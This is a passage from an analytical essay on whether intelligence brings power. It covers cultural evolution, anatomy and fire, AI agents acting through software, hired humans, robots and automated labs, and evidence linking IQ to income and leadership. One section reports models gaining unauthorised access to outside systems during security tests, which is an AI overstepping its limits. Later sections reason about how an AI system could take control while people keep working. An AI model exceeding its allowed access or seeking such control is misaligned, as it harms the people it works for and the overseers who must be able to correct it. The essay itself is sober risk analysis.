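Fay and his colleagues had 543 students make paper planes and required each to look at every plane that the previous "generation" in their group had made. In some groups that was one plane, in others two or four. Over eight generations, average flight distance rose by 1.21 metres in the one-plane groups. It rose by 0.22 metres in the two-plane groups and fell by 0.23 metres in the four-plane groups, but neither of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

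The larger groups had started with better planes to copy, as Henrich would expect, but their members copied less accurately, probably because four designs are hard to keep in mind. People who worked alone and made eight planes in a row improved by 1.38 metres, about as much as the one-plane groups.

This result contradicts the idea that more examples always help, but it is less relevant to hard skills. In Henrich's model, a chain in which each person can copy only one other should get steadily worse at anything difficult. The planes got better, so people could evidently improve them by their own tinkering. A group of four is also tiny compared with the hundreds of learners that a hard skill might need. The experiment does show that learners need some way to find the good examples and ignore the rest. Outside the laboratory, they often rely on reputation.

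Henrich and colleagues describe a case closer to real life, in which the anthropologist Adrian Bell studied women in Tonga who were learning an intricate weaving technique. Their skill followed the lopsided curve Henrich had assumed. Bell used the data to estimate α and β, and concluded that the skill could easily decline if the teachers weren't good enough. Tongans had already lost the technique once, after Europeans arrived, and had begun to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen.

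### Which assumptions matter?

The model simplifies a great deal, so other researchers have changed its assumptions to see whether its results hold. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) replaced the lopsided curve with an ordinary bell curve. Small populations still lost difficult skills, but a population had to shrink further to lose the same amount.

Whom people copy matters more. The archaeologist Adam Powell and colleagues had extended Henrich's model so that children learn first from a parent and then from someone better, if they find one. Vaesen changed the model so that people picked their second teacher at random or copied whatever was most common. The advantage of a large population vanished, because people no longer sought out the most skilled teachers.

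Vaesen and colleagues cite studies in which members of small societies learned mostly from their parents. Henrich and colleagues reply that these studies often asked people to name their teachers, and that people tend to name the first one. Among the Aka of central Africa, most people said they had learned from their parents, but boys also learned to hunt from great elephant hunters. Henrich and colleagues' argument seems stronger, because people could not have adopted new technology such as the crossbow if they had learned only from their parents.

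Learning from parents may still matter more than Henrich's original paper implies. In his model, if people copy the expert only some of the time and their parents otherwise, improvement and decline both slow down, but the threshold stays the same. However, his formula includes no average loss from copying a parent. If children lost as much when copying a parent as when copying the expert, and copied each half of the time, the same derivation would raise the threshold in the example above from 616 people to about 380,000. The threshold would be lower than that if people kept what a parent taught them until they found something better.

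*Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) compares simulated populations of 10 and 500 over 100 generations. In the model, a technique is a string of choices, such as how to hold a stone and where to strike it. When the choices hardly affected one another, the larger population accumulated more improvements. When each choice affected many others, a single copying error could ruin the whole technique. The larger population still produced the best individual performers, but it no longer had a consistent advantage in building on their successes.

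Real technology often has interacting parts, so a large population probably helps least with the most intricate techniques unless people also have good ways of copying them, such as teaching, writing or physical examples to take apart.

### Numbers and connections

A large population helps little in Henrich's model if it is split into small, isolated groups. If ten islands each have 300 people learning the skill in the example above, and nobody travels between them, the average skill on each island falls by 0.72 per generation. If all 3,000 people can learn from whoever is best, the average rises by 1.58 per generation. Powell and colleagues similarly found in simulations that more migration between groups had the same effect as making a single isolated group larger.

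Foragers can have wide networks even though they live in small bands. Henrich and colleagues cite work on the Hadza of Tanzania and the Aché of Paraguay, who learn about toolmaking and other skills from people well beyond their own band. Apes show hints of the same effect. Henrich reports a study of orangutans and chimpanzees in which groups had more local customs when individuals had more chances to spend time with animals outside their close family. Neither the amount of free time nor a shortage of food made a difference.

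More contact isn't always better, though. *Greater than the sum of its parts* (2017) models several populations that make inventions separately, with migrants then bringing the inventions together. People can combine them into things that no population would have made alone, but only if the populations have different inventions. If everyone copied the same expert, as in Henrich's model, there would soon be one tradition and little to combine. A society may do best when its groups are separate enough to try different things but still hear what worked elsewhere.

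The value of a connection also depends on what people are willing to share. A craftsman may keep a method secret from competitors, and a traveller may be afraid to enter a neighbour's territory. Rules that let strangers deal with each other safely can therefore enlarge a collective brain without adding people to it.

### Could small numbers explain the Neanderthals?

Neanderthals had large brains but lived in small groups, so they might show the effect of having few connected minds. Henrich suggests that the size and sociability of their groups may explain why their technology differed from that of modern humans, even without a difference in inborn ability.

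Neanderthals had little genetic variety, and geneticists' estimates of their breeding population range from a few thousand to a few tens of thousands across Europe and western Asia. Many Neanderthals probably met few people outside their own group. If their skills had been as hard to pass on as the skill in the example, a group of a few hundred with no outside contact would have slowly lost them.

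But nobody knows α or β for any Neanderthal skill, and a breeding population isn't the same as the number of people who learn from each other. Limited technology might also have kept Neanderthal numbers small, since people with poorer clothing and weapons can't support as large a population in a cold climate. And Neanderthals who were slightly worse at learning from others would have left much the same archaeological record as Neanderthals who had few people to learn from.

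Even among modern humans, the link between early technology and population is doubtful. Powell and colleagues argued that art, ornaments and finer tools appeared in each region once its population became dense enough. Their own population estimates fitted this in Africa and the Levant but not in much of Asia. Collard and colleagues point out that later estimates from whole genomes fit even less well, because the new behaviour first appeared in Africa while populations were shrinking and reached Europe when the population there was unusually low.

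## How much depends on hands, habitat and other means of acting?

Killer whales live for decades in close families, and neighbouring families can have different calls and ways of hunting. But no matter how many killer whales learned from one another, they could not smelt copper, because fire doesn't burn under water and flippers can't hold a hammer. One reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggested that elephants and killer whales pass on culture but may have the wrong anatomy for discovering fire and farming. If so, some clever animals may lack power mainly because of their bodies and habitats.

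### Clever animals without hands

A dolphin's front limbs are stiff flippers, so it can grip things only with its mouth. Some bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia, wear sponges on their snouts, apparently as protection while they search the seabed for fish. Even a dolphin with hands couldn't fire a pot or melt metal in the sea, because water carries heat away too fast.

Octopuses live in the sea too, but they have eight arms lined with suckers that can grip, pull and taste. Their short, solitary lives probably limit their control over their surroundings more than their arms do.

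Elephants have neither of these problems. They live on land, in families, for up to 60 or 70 years. A trunk can tear branches off a tree, and researchers at Georgia Tech watched an elephant pick up a tortilla chip without breaking it. But an elephant has only one trunk. A person making a stone tool holds and turns the stone in one hand and strikes it with the other. An elephant could pin a stone under its foot, but it would struggle to turn it and hit it at the right angle.

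New Caledonian crows cut hooked tools from twigs with their beaks, holding the twigs steady with their feet. A beak is precise because it sits in front of the eyes. But the crow weighs only about 300 grams, so it could not fell a tree or lift a brick, however good its plan. Small bodies limit animals less when they work together in huge numbers, as termites do, but crows don't build in teams.

### Apes have hands but little technology

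Chimpanzees and bonobos have hands, live on land, and spend their long lives in groups. In the 1990s researchers taught a captive bonobo called Kanzi to knock sharp flakes off a stone and use them to cut a cord to get food. His flakes were cruder than those of early human ancestors, but they worked. Nobody has seen wild apes make stone blades for cutting, although their hands are evidently good enough to make simple ones. Hands may be necessary for technology like ours, but they clearly aren't sufficient.

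Human hands, particularly the thumbs, are more dexterous than ape hands. In *Biomechanics of the human thumb and the evolution of dexterity*, Karakostis, Haeufle and colleagues (2021) studied thumb opposition, the movement that brings the thumb across to meet the fingers and lets a person grip a small object precisely. They used a computer model of one muscle to calculate its torque, or turning force, at the joint at the base of the thumb in five recent humans, five chimpanzees and a range of fossils. Muscle doesn't fossilise, so they ran the model twice for the older fossils, once with human muscle strength and once with chimpanzee muscle strength.

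Even when modeled with human muscles, the thumb of *Australopithecus*, a group of small-brained, upright-walking relatives of ours, fell between a chimpanzee's and a modern human's in efficiency. Two thumb bones from Swartkrans in South Africa, about two million years old, were level with those of modern humans or Neanderthals when modeled with human muscles, and about halfway between chimpanzees and modern humans when modeled with chimpanzee muscles. Karakostis and colleagues conclude that efficient thumb opposition appeared around two million years ago.

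The oldest known stone tools are more than a million years older than that, so our ancestors didn't need such a thumb to start making tools. More likely, improvements in hands and tools each led to improvements in the other. An animal that already got food with stone tools would benefit from a stronger grip, and a stronger grip would make more elaborate tools worth attempting.

*Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago, had an efficient thumb and a brain less than half the size of ours. Archaeologists have found no stone tools that clearly belonged to it. The species might have had good hands without much technology, but the lack of finds is weak evidence, and it may well have used tools.

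The thumb study covers only one muscle and one joint, and most of the extinct species are represented by a single individual. Researchers also disagree about whether the Swartkrans bones came from early *Homo* or from *Paranthropus*, a side branch that left no living descendants. If they came from *Paranthropus*, excellent thumbs did not keep that lineage from dying out.

### When did people control fire?

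Using fire is easier than making it. Someone can carry a burning branch home from a wildfire and keep the fire going for weeks without knowing how to start one.

The oldest candidates for fire use are two sites in Kenya from about 1.5 million years ago. At one of them, Chesowanja, the evidence is a few lumps of baked clay found among stone tools. *The discovery of fire by humans* points out that a natural fire nearby could have baked the clay. The evidence is stronger at Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa, which contains ash, burned plants and burned bone from about a million years ago. Cuddihy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Burn Selection*, call it the earliest undisputed case of controlled fire, partly because wildfires seldom burn inside caves. Stepka, Azuri and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)*, detected fire at a site in Israel that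 has no visible signs of it. Other early fires may have gone unnoticed in the same way, so fire use before 500,000 years ago may have been more common than the few finds suggest.

Fire-making is more disputed. At Barnham in eastern England, archaeologists found sediments heated by fire about 415,000 years ago, cracked flint handaxes, and two fragments of pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when struck with flint. Pyrite is rare in the area, so the excavators think people brought it there to light fires, according to Nature Asia's *Archaeology* (2025). The previous oldest evidence of fire-making, from Neanderthal sites in France, was about 50,000 years old.

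*This could be the oldest evidence of fire-making* (Metcalfe, 2025) reports that other specialists had mixed reactions to the Barnham study. Wil Roebroeks of Leiden University thought the excavators were "stretching the evidence". Dennis Sandgathe of Simon Fraser University found their case quite compelling, but thought fire-making must still have been very rare at the time. Sandgathe had earlier proposed that European Neanderthals relied on wildfires for their campfires. *Use it or lose it* defends that idea against the French evidence of wear marks on handaxes. It objects that nobody found pyrite on the tools, and that the person who made the comparison marks already knew how they were supposed to look. The Barnham pyrite helps answer the first objection, but it comes from a different site and a much earlier time.

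The start of cooking is even harder to date. By about 1.8 million years ago, early *Homo erectus* had a brain nearly twice the size of a chimpanzee's, and by about 1.5 million years ago, jaws and teeth had shrunk. Cooked food could explain both, because it takes less chewing and yields more energy. But these changes began well before the fires at Wonderwerk. Either people were cooking long before the earliest undisputed hearth, or something else, such as eating more meat or pounding food with stones, started the changes. Cuddihy and colleagues accept that fire may not have been the only cause.

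Fire eventually made pottery, metal, glass and engines possible. People first smelted copper, in furnaces hotter than 1,100°C, about 7,000 years ago, nearly a million years after the fires at Wonderwerk. Some kites and falcons also use fire, but only for hunting, as far as anyone knows. They pick up smouldering sticks and drop them on unburnt ground, then eat the animals that flee.

### Why animals can't isolate the cause

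An experimenter would want a species that had everything humans have except hands, and another that had everything except fire. No such species exists.

| Animal | Grasps with | Fire possible where it lives | Long life in company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | mouth | no | yes |
| Octopuses | eight arms | no | no |
| Elephants | one trunk | yes | yes |
| Crows | beak and feet | yes | yes |
| Chimpanzees | hands and feet | yes | yes |
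| Humans | hands | yes | yes |

Chimpanzees have all three things in the table but little power, so the three together aren't enough. We can't tell from the table which of them is necessary, because only one species in it has much power. For dolphins we can reason from chemistry instead, since wood won't burn in seawater however clever they are. But a much cleverer dolphin might still gain power without fire, perhaps by breeding other sea animals to do things for it.

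Bodies and minds also evolve together. Mind Matters' *The “superintelligent AI myth”* quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that the human brain comes with built-in expectations of a body with grasping hands, and that human intelligence needs these expectations to take control of that body. An ability to plan long sequences of manual work would be little use to a whale, so natural selection is unlikely to have produced it. Whales may therefore lack power both because they have no hands and because, without hands, they never evolved a mind for building things.

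This second handicap doesn't apply to AI. Language models have no hands, but they learned from the writing of people who do, so they can already explain how to build a furnace, even though they lack a way to build one themselves.

### Software and money

An AI agent acts most directly through software. It can write and run programs, send messages and use websites, so it can do much of what a person can do from a keyboard. It can also reach other people's computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Software can also operate machinery, but only machinery that somebody has built, connected and maintained.

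An agent can order goods or hire people if a person or company has given it a way to pay, whether or not the law lets it own property or sign contracts itself. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents offer people paid tasks and holds the money in escrow until the job is done. It advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire.

### People who take instructions from AI

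Agents have made little use of RentAHuman so far. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, analysed 779 job listings. Of these, 676 (87%) were labelled as posted by humans and 72 (9%) as posted by agents, though nobody outside the company can verify the labels. Only about half of the jobs needed a physical body. In one that did, an artist paid someone $70 to stand in a square in Budapest for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them, although the artist had arranged the job himself.

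The programmer Jeff Kaufman expects this kind of work to grow quickly. In *Teleoperated Humans* (2026), he argues that AI will affect the physical world in the near future mostly by telling people what to do, and much less through robots. Satellite navigation systems already direct drivers this way. The system chooses the route, while the driver steers and watches for pedestrians.

Kaufman's own example is getting an app into Apple's Mac App Store. He set the goal, and an AI agent worked out the steps, changed the program to meet Apple's rules, and gave him a list of buttons to press. It left him the tasks it couldn't do, such as recording a video of himself whistling and registering as a developer. He followed the instructions without trying to understand them, and Apple accepted the app on the first attempt. He thinks he couldn't have done this alone.

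He then extends the idea to manual trades. Electricians, mechanics and health technicians earn much of their pay for what they know, and he thinks most people could do most of an electrician's work with an expert watching over their shoulder. A novice wearing glasses with a camera might do 90% of the job, leaving the rest to professionals. He expects this to start in trades that often require no licence, such as air-conditioning repair, and to reach surgery last.

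His evidence is thin for such a large prediction. The work on the app took place almost entirely on a computer, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, but a beginner who touches the wrong wire could be killed. Apprentice electricians also spend years learning manual skills and how to spot trouble, and spoken guidance may be a poor substitute for that training. But even if the prediction is only partly right, and guided novices can do just half of the work in a few large trades, AI systems will have a great many people available to do physical work for them.

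### Robots

Robots would let AI systems act without asking anybody. Factories worldwide already use more than four million industrial robots, but most repeat a fixed set of movements in a place engineers have arranged for them. A robot plumber would have to work in a different kitchen on each job.

Developers don't have enough examples to teach robots such work. Written text is little help, because people don't usually write down how their fingers move when they scrub a pan. Robotics companies are therefore paying people to wear a camera while they do household jobs (Komando, 2026, *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*). An AI laboratory is offering free plumbing, electrical and heating repairs in three cities so that wearable sensors can record the work (Tom's Hardware, *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities*).

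The companies would hardly go to this expense if their robots could already do the jobs reliably. The recordings may solve the problem, though. A skill that one robot learns can be copied to every similar robot, whereas each human plumber has to learn it individually.

### Automated laboratories

A laboratory is easier to automate than a kitchen, because engineers can design the whole room around the robots. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins in a liquid mixture, without growing living cells. The model designed a batch of mixtures, robots made and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. Before the robots made a batch, a separate program rejected any experiment they could not physically carry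 out.

The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. Once GPT-5 had a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers, it took three rounds and two months to beat the best previous recipe, cutting production costs by 40%. The result covers a single protein, and people still had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedures. But the model chose thousands of physical experiments that nobody had specified in advance, which is much more than advising scientists.

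Laboratory work is also slow compared with software. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) noted that AI had advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics, because progress in biology depends on laboratory work. A computer can check a mathematical proof without a physical experiment, but a laboratory test can't finish until the chemicals have reacted.

### Where thinking ends and testing begins

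A result from November 2026 shows how far reasoning can get before somebody has to run an experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, which biologists usually do with specialised AI models. One task was to design binders, small proteins shaped to stick to a chosen target protein. A binder can be a first step towards a medicine.

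凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 designed protein shapes to fit five targets. Specialised models then filled in the amino acids, the units that make up a protein, and picked the candidates for testing. Of 322 candidates, 35 (10.9%) stuck to their target in the laboratory, with at least one success for every target. RFdiffusion, a specialised model, had a 19% success rate in its original paper, though the two rates come from separate experiments.

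So 287 designs failed, though all had looked promising enough to test. If each design has the same independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n designs works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 90% chance of at least one success, a laboratory would need to test about 20 designs at GPT-6.2's success rate and 11 at RFdiffusion's.

In an easier task, the models redesigned the parts of existing antibody fragments that bind to the target. Of 182 new sequences, 128 (70%) worked, and at that rate testing two designs would usually be enough to find one that works. Better design greatly reduces testing, but somebody still has to make the protein and check whether it binds. A protein that binds is still far from being a medicine, which also has to be safe in a living body.

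On a computer-based test of protein design, 43.7% of the designs from a newer, unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 had scored slightly below RFdiffusion. Nobody knows yet how well the newer model's designs will do in a laboratory. Anthropic is also working on protein design. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) asked how much of the expertise and labour in a design project an AI agent could supply, and listed "Claude Science" as a co-author. Specialists used to spend days choosing and running the software for such a project. If agents take over that work, physical testing will account for a larger share of the remaining time and cost.

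### Does an AI system need hands of its own?

The most powerful people act mostly through others who carry out their instructions. A president doesn't lay roads or fly bombers, and a chief executive may never have touched the company's products. An AI system could have great power in the same way, so its lack of a body is a much weaker safeguard than a whale's lack of hands.

Unlike hands, people can refuse a task, ask questions, warn others or do the job badly on purpose. How much protection this gives depends on how much they understand. Pérez Colomé describes a RentAHuman job in Porto that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. Somebody did it, although the listing gave no reason. The task was harmless, and most people would presumably want an explanation for something that looked dangerous. But a worker who sees only a small piece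 of a plan may have no way to tell what the plan is for.

Kaufman paid just enough attention to his instructions to make sure he wasn't doing anything stupid, and he expects people to pay even less as the systems improve. He thinks this way of working will probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would speed up AI development and leave society less time to prepare. If he is right that people will pay less attention, human judgement will also become a weaker check as AI systems direct more physical work.

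### What an AI system would need to do without people

An AI system would find it much harder to do without people altogether than to work through them. Its weights can be stored on a disk for years, but it can act only while computers are running. Those computers need electricity, which requires power plants, fuel or sunlight, and transmission lines that storms can bring down. They also need cooling and constant repair. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, the training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the restarts, but it couldn't replace broken chips.

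Making new chips is harder still. A single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and it depends on specialist suppliers of lenses, mirrors and lasers. Chip factories also need extremely pure chemicals and engineers who know the equipment's quirks, some of which aren't written down.

To replace all these people, an AI system would need robots that could mine, build, deliver and repair, including making and repairing more robots. Even if robots did 99% of the jobs, people who still did one essential job could stop the rest by staying at home. A system that works through people has an easier task, because it needs only some people who are willing to do each job.

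An AI system that understood that it depended on people to maintain its computers would have a strong reason not to harm them, at least until robots could take over. While that dependence lasts, a sudden attack on all of humanity is less likely to serve the system's goals. But the dependence gives much less protection against a system that gains control while people carry on working. Medieval kings depended on peasants for food but still ruled them, because the peasants could seldom all stop work together. Likewise, the engineers who run power plants and chip factories could cut off an AI system only if they realised they needed to and enough of them acted at once.

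## Among people, how much power does greater intelligence bring?

Comparing people avoids most of the problems of comparing species. Two Swedish men born in the same year have the same sort of hands, inherited much the same culture and live under the same laws. If the more intelligent of two such men usually ends up with much more power, intelligence is a likely reason, though he may also have had richer parents or stayed in school longer.

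Nobody has a direct measure of power, so researchers use income, rank and political office instead. Income is the crudest of these, because a surgeon may earn more than the mayor but has much less say in how the city develops.

### What a correlation of 0.24 means

Jay Zagorsky followed 7,403 Americans for 25 years and found a correlation of 0.30 between their intelligence scores and their later income, according to a Macmillan textbook. *Childhood Cognitive Ability Predicts Adult Financial Well-Being* reports a correlation of 0.24 between intelligence at age ten and monthly income 43 years later. Intelligence correlates more strongly with schooling and job prestige than with income, at about 0.50 in a meta-analysis of 65 studies cited in *Longitudinal associations between cognitive ability and socioeconomic status are partially genetic* (Kajonius, 2026).

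Suppose the correlation between intelligence and income is 0.24, on a scale where 0 means the two have no tendency to rise together and 1 means that one predicts the other exactly. IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely people spread around the average, at 15 points. Someone with an IQ of 130 is therefore two standard deviations above average and outscores about 98% of people. Multiplying 2 by 0.24 gives 0.48, so we should expect their income to be about half a standard deviation above average. If both measures follow a bell curve, they would earn more than 68% of people.

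Real incomes don't follow a bell curve, so it is safer to treat this as a person's rank. On the same assumption, for two people picked at random, the chance that the cleverer one also earns more is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between intelligence and income.

| Correlation | Share of the variation that intelligence accounts for | Typical rank of someone with an IQ of 130 | Chance that the cleverer of two people ranks higher |
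|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 6% | above 68% of people | 58% |
| 0.30 | 9% | above 73% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 25% | above 84% | 67% |

Grace estimates in the AI Impacts essay that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. This extra income is sizable, but it doesn't buy much influence.

A weak correlation can still greatly change the odds of an extreme result. If IQ and income have a correlation of 0.24, someone with an IQ of 130 is nearly three times as likely as the average person to be among the top 1% of earners, though their chance is still only about 3%.

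### Does intelligence stop mattering at the top?

Sweden, Finland and Norway gave intelligence tests to young men called up for military service, and researchers have matched the scores to the men's later careers. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) did this for 59,000 Swedish men. Better-paid men had higher scores on average, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Beyond that, average scores levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. One of the researchers told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck and the social environment someone is born into probably play a major role at the top.

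Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö then looked for the same plateau in neighbouring Finland and Norway, using records on more than 350,000 men in each country, and didn't find it. According to their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), average ability rose fastest among the very highest earners. Men with the lowest scores were almost absent from that group.

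*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), an earlier draft on the Finnish data alone, found that the Finnish and Swedish results looked remarkably similar for the lower 90% of earners. They differed only in the top tenth, and Terviö called the reason a mystery. His figures included business income, while the Swedish ones covered wages, which might matter. Statistics Finland had also replaced the very highest wages with a lower figure, but that should have made a plateau more likely.

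The evidence against the plateau comes from two countries and far more men, so the plateau looks more like a peculiarity of Sweden or its data than a general rule. But the studies found similar scores among top earners. In Finland and Norway, the top 1% scored about one standard deviation higher than men with middling incomes, which is close to the Swedish plateau. About one person in six is at least one standard deviation above average, so the typical top earner is clever but not exceptional.

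### Chief executives

A chief executive directs other people's work, which is closer to power than earning a high salary. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the test scores of 1.3 million Swedish men, of whom 26,000 ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company, with assets of more than about $1.3 billion, had scored higher on cognitive ability at age 18 than 83% of men, which means more than 200,000 men in the sample had scored higher than he did.

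He stood out more in an interview that psychologists used to judge traits such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility, scoring higher than 92% of men. He was also taller than 74% of them. An extra centimetre of height predicted becoming a chief executive about as strongly as an extra 0.9 IQ points.

These three traits explain little of what chief executives earn. Those at large companies earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and nearly ten times as much after Adams and colleagues controlled for the traits. Owning the company could also make up for a lower score. Chief executives who had founded or inherited a family firm scored about half a standard deviation lower on cognitive ability than those who ran non-family firms.

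Even among men who had gone into management, ability was far from enough to make someone chief executive of a large company. Adams and colleagues looked at managers separately because most very clever men may not want to run a company. About 18,000 of the managers had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief executive, and they outnumbered the large-company chief executives by more than 100 to one. The check is also useful for thinking about AI, because an AI system that sought power would resemble an ambitious manager more than a gifted mathematician who doesn't want to manage anybody.

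### Politicians

Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues did the same for Swedish politics in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017). Elected councillors scored higher than candidates who had lost, and mayors scored higher still, at 0.68 standard deviations (about 10 IQ points) above the average man. Members of parliament scored slightly higher than mayors, at 0.84 standard deviations (about 13 points) above average, even though Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament.

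Family background doesn't explain most of the politicians' advantage. Elected politicians also outscored their own brothers, and that gap was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population.

Doctors had higher cognitive scores than any group of politicians or chief executives in the study. Academic economists and political scientists also had very high cognitive scores, but their leadership scores were among the lowest.

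### Leaders and gifted children

The evidence on leadership more generally is similar. *Intelligence and Leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. The correlation rose to 0.27 after correcting for many of the samples having a narrower range of intelligence than the general population. Leadership also correlated more strongly with how intelligent people seemed to others than with their scores on written tests.

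Children of exceptional ability often do very well as adults, but few become powerful. In *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later*, Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014) followed 1,650 Americans who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at age 13. About four decades later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university and 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. Both figures are far above those for the general population.

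### If intelligence brings power, why don't geniuses rule?

LeCun has argued that people could stay in charge of machines smarter than themselves, because the smartest people don't dominate the others, and politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are. The example of the Swedish doctors supports his point. But intelligence still seems to matter, since average scores rose from losing candidates to councillors to mayors.

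His remark about staff also suggests one reason the correlations are so low. Leaders can hire intelligent people, so someone with money or office doesn't need to be very intelligent themselves. But this works only as long as the staff do what the leader wants. Stalin, for example, built his power from an administrative post that his rivals underestimated.

Chollet made a similar argument in a 2017 essay to support his wider claim that intelligence resides mostly in civilisation. He wrote that if a person's brain determined what they could achieve, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that had defeated everyone else and take over the world. He thinks they don't, and that a machine with a superhuman brain wouldn't either.

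Grace argues in the AI Impacts essay that intelligence helps people gain power, but so do money, social standing, allies, a reputation for being trustworthy, and not facing discrimination. An AI system might have little of any of these other advantages. She notes that Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs, is not a major force in the world, and that brilliant people are not obviously much more successful than others.

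Grace also notices that writers, actors and comedians often become famous by displaying their intelligence, while scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions, less often become rich or famous. If intelligence were very useful for strategy, using it that way should bring at least as much wealth and fame as displaying it. She admits that the difference may only reflect which professions give most of the rewards to a few stars. But the leadership studies fit her suspicion that displaying intelligence brings more success than using it, because seeming clever was more closely associated with leadership than scoring well on tests was.

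Grace separates two assumptions that people often merge. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to gain a larger share of it later. The second is that whoever is more intelligent will gain a larger share, even if a rival starts with more money, allies and authority. A takeover by an intelligent machine without allies would require the second assumption, which Grace knows of no good reason to believe. The Swedish evidence counts against it within the human range of intelligence, since founders and heirs kept control of their companies despite lower scores.

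### Are all human minds too similar to tell?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, published Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* in 2017. Yudkowsky argues that all humans occupy "one tiny little dot" in the space of possible minds. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, so his career can't show what such a brain could do.

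Yudkowsky supports this with an argument from genetics. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes to work together, and half the population had each gene. Only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to strongly favour the separate genes. Complex abilities therefore must be nearly universal in a species. On this view, a genius has the same mental machinery as everyone else, but somewhat better tuned.

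He also asks why Chollet's reasoning wouldn't apply equally to apes. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, yet people have walked on the Moon. He also describes AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in three days by playing against itself and ended up far better than any human. Not even John von Neumann could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and then beaten the best players, but human limits at Go turned out to be no guide to a machine's limits.

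A low correlation between intelligence and income among humans doesn't mean that intelligence has little effect, because the correlation depends partly on how much people differ in intelligence. If the correlation is 0.30 now, it would rise to 0.95 in a population whose members differed ten times as much, assuming each extra point of intelligence was worth the same and everything else stayed unchanged. The luck and connections that decide most careers today would hardly matter in comparison.

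The same assumption gives a much less dramatic result for a single exceptional mind in today's society. With a correlation of 0.30, someone ten standard deviations above average in intelligence would typically be three above average in income. That would put them ahead of all but about one person in 740, which would make them rich but wouldn't make them a ruler. Nobody knows whether each extra point of intelligence would still add as much income so far beyond the human range. The benefits might level off, or a cleverer mind might find ways of gaining power that no human has thought of.

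### What chess shows about the human range

Grace doubts that the human range is narrow. She measures it in chess, because Elo ratings apply to any player, including one that moves at random, whereas IQ only ranks people against other people. She puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points, and the gap between amateur and random play at somewhere between 400 and 2,800. The human range is therefore large compared with the distance below it. She adds that computers took about four decades to cross the human range, from amateur level in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997.

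These figures are shaky, as Grace acknowledges. With the lower one, the human range is five times as wide as the gap beneath it, and with the higher one, it is narrower than that gap. Her comparison also covers only intelligence below the human range, while Yudkowsky's argument depends on how much room there is above it.

The best chess programs are rated roughly 700 points above the best human, although programs mostly play each other, so the two scales may not match exactly. That gap is much smaller than the 2,000 points between the best and worst people, but it should still be enough to win almost every game. In the Elo system, a player who is d points ahead should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game on average, counting a draw as half, which is about 0.98 for a 700-point lead.

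Better chess players win this reliably because both sides start with equal pieces and can see the whole board. People competing for power usually start with very unequal resources, and much of what they need to know is hidden. They also can't play millions of practice games, as AlphaGo Zero did. So neither chess nor Go is good evidence that a more intelligent competitor would win a struggle for power against people who already have money and authority.

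Yudkowsky's rocket example is weak evidence too, because astronauts differ from chimpanzees in their culture and organisation as well as their brains. But he is right in his main point that we can't infer the limits of intelligence from the most intelligent people who have lived. Chollet's argument relies on that inference, but Grace's doesn't, because she claims only that people who expect intelligence to overcome every other advantage haven't shown that it will.

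### How far above the human level?

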